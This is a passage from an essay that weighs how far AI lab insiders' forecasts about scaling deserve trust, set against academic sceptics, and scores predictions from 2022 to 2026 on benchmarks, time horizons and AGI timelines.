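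The wording of AAAI's question makes the overlap larger. "Scaling up current approaches" excludes methods that hadn't been invented in early 2025, and no laboratory has said it will stop looking for new ones. Even Altman, who is betting on an undiscovered architecture, could answer "unlikely". A respondent who considered reinforcement learning on checkable tasks a new approach could also have answered "unlikely" and still expected everything that has happened since.

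The AI100 panel warns that scaling is running into data and compute constraints. Stanford HAI, which also runs AI100, covered many of the same developments earlier in 2026 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). That report concluded that "AI capability is not plateauing," as quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Both statements are true, because the second is about test results, which can keep rising for some time after data and compute become scarce.

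A critic can also object to the spending without predicting a technical limit. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, Landymore quotes the view that the vast investments in scaling always seemed "misplaced". That can be true even if every larger model improves, because the money would have been more useful elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how far a model's skills carry over to tasks it wasn't trained for. AAAI's panel sides with the doubters. According to The Decoder, the panel identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory (the ability to store and recall particular experiences). Lab staff have more data on this question than outsiders do, but nobody has settled it.

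### What people inside can see

Insiders have evidence nobody else has, which is the best reason to take them seriously. For 21 months, only OpenAI's staff knew that GPT-4.5, despite its weak reception, predicted text better than GPT-4.

However, the people training the model couldn't tell from its loss curve whether customers would find it useful, and the curves for OpenAI's other released models were nearly flat. An insider who relied on loss curves alone would have had mixed evidence in 2025 and good reason for optimism only in 2026.

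METR's stay at Anthropic was close to a test of whether private evidence matters. The case for a lasting acceleration was stronger when the unreleased models were included, so access changed what the outside evaluators could conclude, though it did not make them certain.

Researchers at AI labs also make many small predictions and soon find out whether they were right. They try a recipe on small models, forecast the loss of a larger one and then train it. In one public example, DeepMind correctly predicted from small runs that Chinchilla would beat Gopher. Seeing such forecasts come true gives researchers more confidence in scaling laws than reading about them would.

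The faulty advice of 2020 is a reason for less confidence, and accurate forecasts of loss don't guarantee accurate forecasts of ability. The experience of people who train models therefore supports confidence in the next training run much more than confidence that scaling will lead to AGI.

Staff use new models months before customers do, often for most of the working day. Daily use reveals strengths that a benchmark can miss, which may explain why nearly all the researchers in OpenAI's poll preferred its newest model to a human engineer. But their work is mostly programming and experiments, which models do best. A novelist or a roboticist who used a model as much would probably be less impressed. Personal impressions can also be very inaccurate, and METR gave little weight to the productivity estimates of Anthropic's staff.

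Finally, people who have worked in the field for several years have heard earlier warnings that scaling would stop working, most prominently in late 2024, and watched progress continue. This experience should lower anyone's trust in the next warning, but a real limit could still follow a series of false alarms, so it matters whether the new warning has better evidence. The claim that good human text will run short has more support than most of the earlier warnings because it rests on an estimate of how much text there is.

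### The case against deferring to insiders

About a month after the leaks, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, urged everyone, especially journalists, to stop deferring to insiders' forecasts. They objected that the industry had changed its story within weeks on very little new information. They also thought it premature to conclude that scaling had ended, because developers might still find new data, such as video, or fix technical faults in their largest runs.

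They reject the usual reasons for trusting insiders. Many companies are close to the leading edge, and some publish their models, so private knowledge gives a lead of a few months at most, which matters little for a three-year forecast. Universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and the forecasts are mostly simple extrapolations that take little expertise. Outcomes also depend heavily on business and social conditions, as they did with self-driving cars, which insiders expected much too early for most of a decade. Whistleblowers who had hinted at secret knowledge turned out to be speculating like everyone else, at least about the safety of the models themselves.

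Outsiders also see an obvious reason for insiders to exaggerate. Sutskever praised scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money. He began to stress the limits of scaling once he ran a startup that had to convince investors it could compete with much less capital than its rivals.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, which fits the claim that the lead is short. But a lead of that length matters more when models improve quickly. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, someone four months behind sees systems that can handle tasks only half as long. Some private evidence also stays private for much longer than a few months, as GPT-4.5's loss did.

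Academics understand the methods, but AAAI's panel acknowledges that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop. Few academics have therefore dealt first-hand with the problems that appear only in very large training runs.

The argument from financial interest is hard to use. Narayanan and colleagues use interest to explain both Sutskever's praise for scaling and his later doubts, so it can't show which view was right. Critics have interests too. Some researchers who think scaling isn't enough are raising large sums to build an alternative. University researchers would also gain if scaling ended, and Narayanan and colleagues welcome the prospect that academics could then compete with big companies on fairly even terms. It makes sense to discount statements from anyone with a stake and look for evidence that the speaker could not easily have selected or shaped.

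Financial interest probably affects what companies publish more than what their researchers believe. OpenAI released no loss series during the flat years, when the figures would have supported the sceptics. Anthropic also cut parts of METR's report, so outsiders have only what the company chose to show.

The sudden change of story in 2024 can also be read more charitably, as staff with doubts becoming willing to voice them anonymously rather than the industry changing its view as a group. Employees who told reporters that their own models had disappointed were speaking against their employers' interest. Altman and Amodei, who had the most to lose, did not say that scaling was over.

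Selection is a more serious problem than the essay allows for. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers believe in scaling, and that 30 per cent of the believers and 10 per cent of the others join a laboratory. Believers then make up 90 of the 160 laboratory staff, or 56 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of those who stay outside, even though nobody has learned anything. The gap grows when doubters such as LeCun and Sutskever leave. Surveying the same people before and after they join a laboratory could separate the effect of selection from the effect of what they see there.

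Deferring to insiders therefore makes most sense for claims about the next few months and about models that only insiders have tested, particularly when evaluators such as those at METR have had access. It makes least sense for the date of AGI or for economic effects, because those depend on evidence that no laboratory has, and because the people most likely to work at a laboratory held strong views before they joined.

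### The record since 2022

Narayanan and colleagues wanted someone to collect a decade of predictions by prominent insiders and score them systematically. The predictions below are the ones people remember, so they are not a fair sample, but they show the kinds of mistakes each side makes.

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting questions related to catastrophic risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to the gold-medal result AI systems achieved at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the field also thought it unlikely, but gave it a higher chance, 8.6 per cent.

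| Made in | By | Forecast | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Olympiad gold very unlikely | Too low: achieved in July 2025 |
| 2023 | Amodei | 10 per cent chance that a lack of data stalls scaling | No stall so far |
| By 2024 | Staff at three laboratories | Bigger gains from the next models | Too high |
| Late 2024 | Altman | No wall | Right overall, early for pre-training |
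| Late 2024 | Amodei | $100 billion training runs possible within a few years | No known run comes close |
| Late 2024 | Sutskever | The end of pre-training in its familiar form | Unclear: loss fell again, largely through better methods |
| Late 2024 | Narayanan and colleagues | Fast but uneven gains from run-time compute | Right |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | An 80 per cent horizon of 3.4 hours by year's end | Almost reached within three weeks |

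Altman's claim shows why the date matters. Capability scores kept rising after 2024, but anyone who took "no wall" as a promise about pre-training would have waited more than a year for the loss of OpenAI's main models to start falling again.

Narayanan and colleagues have one of the better forecasting records, partly because they made specific claims. They expected longer reasoning to help most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and to do little for writing. They also found that reasoning models were still poor agents. On their test of reproducing the code behind research papers, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 24 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older type of model, scored 38 per cent. They blamed problems that looked fairly easy to fix, such as training without feedback from running code, and said that fixing them could lead to agents that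 build complex, working apps. Developers have since trained models in thousands of environments that provide such feedback, and agents now do much of the programming at the laboratories.

They were too cautious about how far the method could go. They doubted that generating millions of tokens would help with real problems, but by 2026 a system that used 7.6 million tokens per problem had beaten GPT-5 on hard programming questions. Those were competition problems, so the result doesn't fully resolve the doubt about real ones. They also saw signs that reinforcement learning would stay confined to narrow domains, as it had with games. It has since spread well beyond games, though mostly to other tasks that a program can check.

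They claimed that AI's economic effects depend much more on products and adoption than on capability. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way", which gives this claim some support. So sceptics about AI's economic effects and optimists about its capability can both be right at the same time.

The LEAP forecast began to look too low while the survey was still open. On 8 May 2026, METR published an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts' median. Forecasters estimated from index scores in the autumn that the horizon was six to nine hours. If they are right, models have reached or nearly reached the eight-hour mark that experts expected in 2030. However, those estimates are not measurements, and the horizon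 on real tasks inside OpenAI was far shorter.

Forecasters sympathetic to scaling have also underestimated it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits a model by Cotra that estimated how much compute AGI would need by comparison with biology. A later review found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to the model, had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Revised calculations move the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043, and the article's author thinks even 2043 now feels late.

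In a talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge also looked back at the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Those insiders were AI experts in general, so the error reflects more on established researchers than on the staff of a few companies. It is a reason to be less certain of the new panel's warning about data and cost, though it doesn't refute it. The panel seems to agree. According to Smith's list of its takeaways, it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

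Forecasters who expect AGI soon have revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the forecasts of three researchers at AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened them slightly further. Tracking the same people matters because a group's average can shift when its membership changes, even if nobody has changed their mind.

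In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's went from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people stayed close to their first answer. The superforecasters' average, which started lower than the experts', rose about twice as much.

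The sceptics' most specific forecast, Ord's noticeable slowdown from 2027, has not yet come due.
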